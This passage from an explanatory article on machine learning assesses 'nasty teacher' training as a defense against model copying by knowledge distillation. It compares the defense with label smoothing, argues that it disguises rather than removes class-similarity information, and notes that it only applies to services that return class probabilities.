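The same experiments also tested teachers trained with label smoothing, which is not meant as a defense but also tends to make a teacher less useful for distillation. The label-smoothed teachers were more accurate than the nasty ones for all four teacher networks, by 0.03 to 1.14 points. The nasty teacher produced the weaker student in four of the six cases under ordinary distillation, but under the best of the seven methods the label-smoothed teacher did. Label smoothing may therefore give an owner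 much the same protection against a determined copier, without the second training run or the loss of accuracy.

### Removed or only disguised?

Ma and colleagues wanted to disturb the wrong-class probabilities enough that a student could learn nothing useful from them. Jandial and colleagues argue that the nasty teacher only hides the relationships between classes. The results from students trained without labels support the second view. The nasty teacher's top answers on its own training images are nearly all right, so they add almost nothing to the true labels. A student that beats the baseline trained on those labels must therefore be learning something from the rest of the output.

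The training objective gives a reason to expect this, since an output can differ greatly from the normal teacher's and still carry the same information. In the cat example, the nasty teacher put its false peak on truck, the class that the normal teacher rated lowest. If it did this for every image, its outputs would still identify the class least like the image. A reversed ranking contains as much information as the original, although a student that copies it directly will learn the wrong ranking.

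To remove the information, an owner would have to make the outputs for all images of a class nearly identical. A student would then learn little more from them than from smoothed labels. Ye and colleagues' defense aims for this, but the nasty objective contains nothing that encourages it. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of the earlier defenses to the remaining variation within each class, which a student can still learn from at a suitable temperature.

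Some of the recovered accuracy may come from regularisation, which label smoothing also provides, rather than from information in the teacher's outputs. Margins of about 0.9 to 1.5 points over label smoothing suggest that some useful information reaches the student, but margins below 0.2 could occur even if none does. Nasty training probably damages the similarity information as well as disguising it, but no experiment has measured how much survives.

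### Which services the method can protect

Nasty training applies only to classifiers that return a probability for every class, or enough of the probabilities to show the false peaks. A service that returns only the top label exposes no probabilities to distort. For services that return scores, Jandial and colleagues also consider adding random noise, but this generally lowers the model's performance and makes its failures hard to trace.

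When a language model service returns only text, a copier never sees the probabilities that nasty training distorts. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a different defense for language models, fine-tuning the teacher with reinforcement learning.
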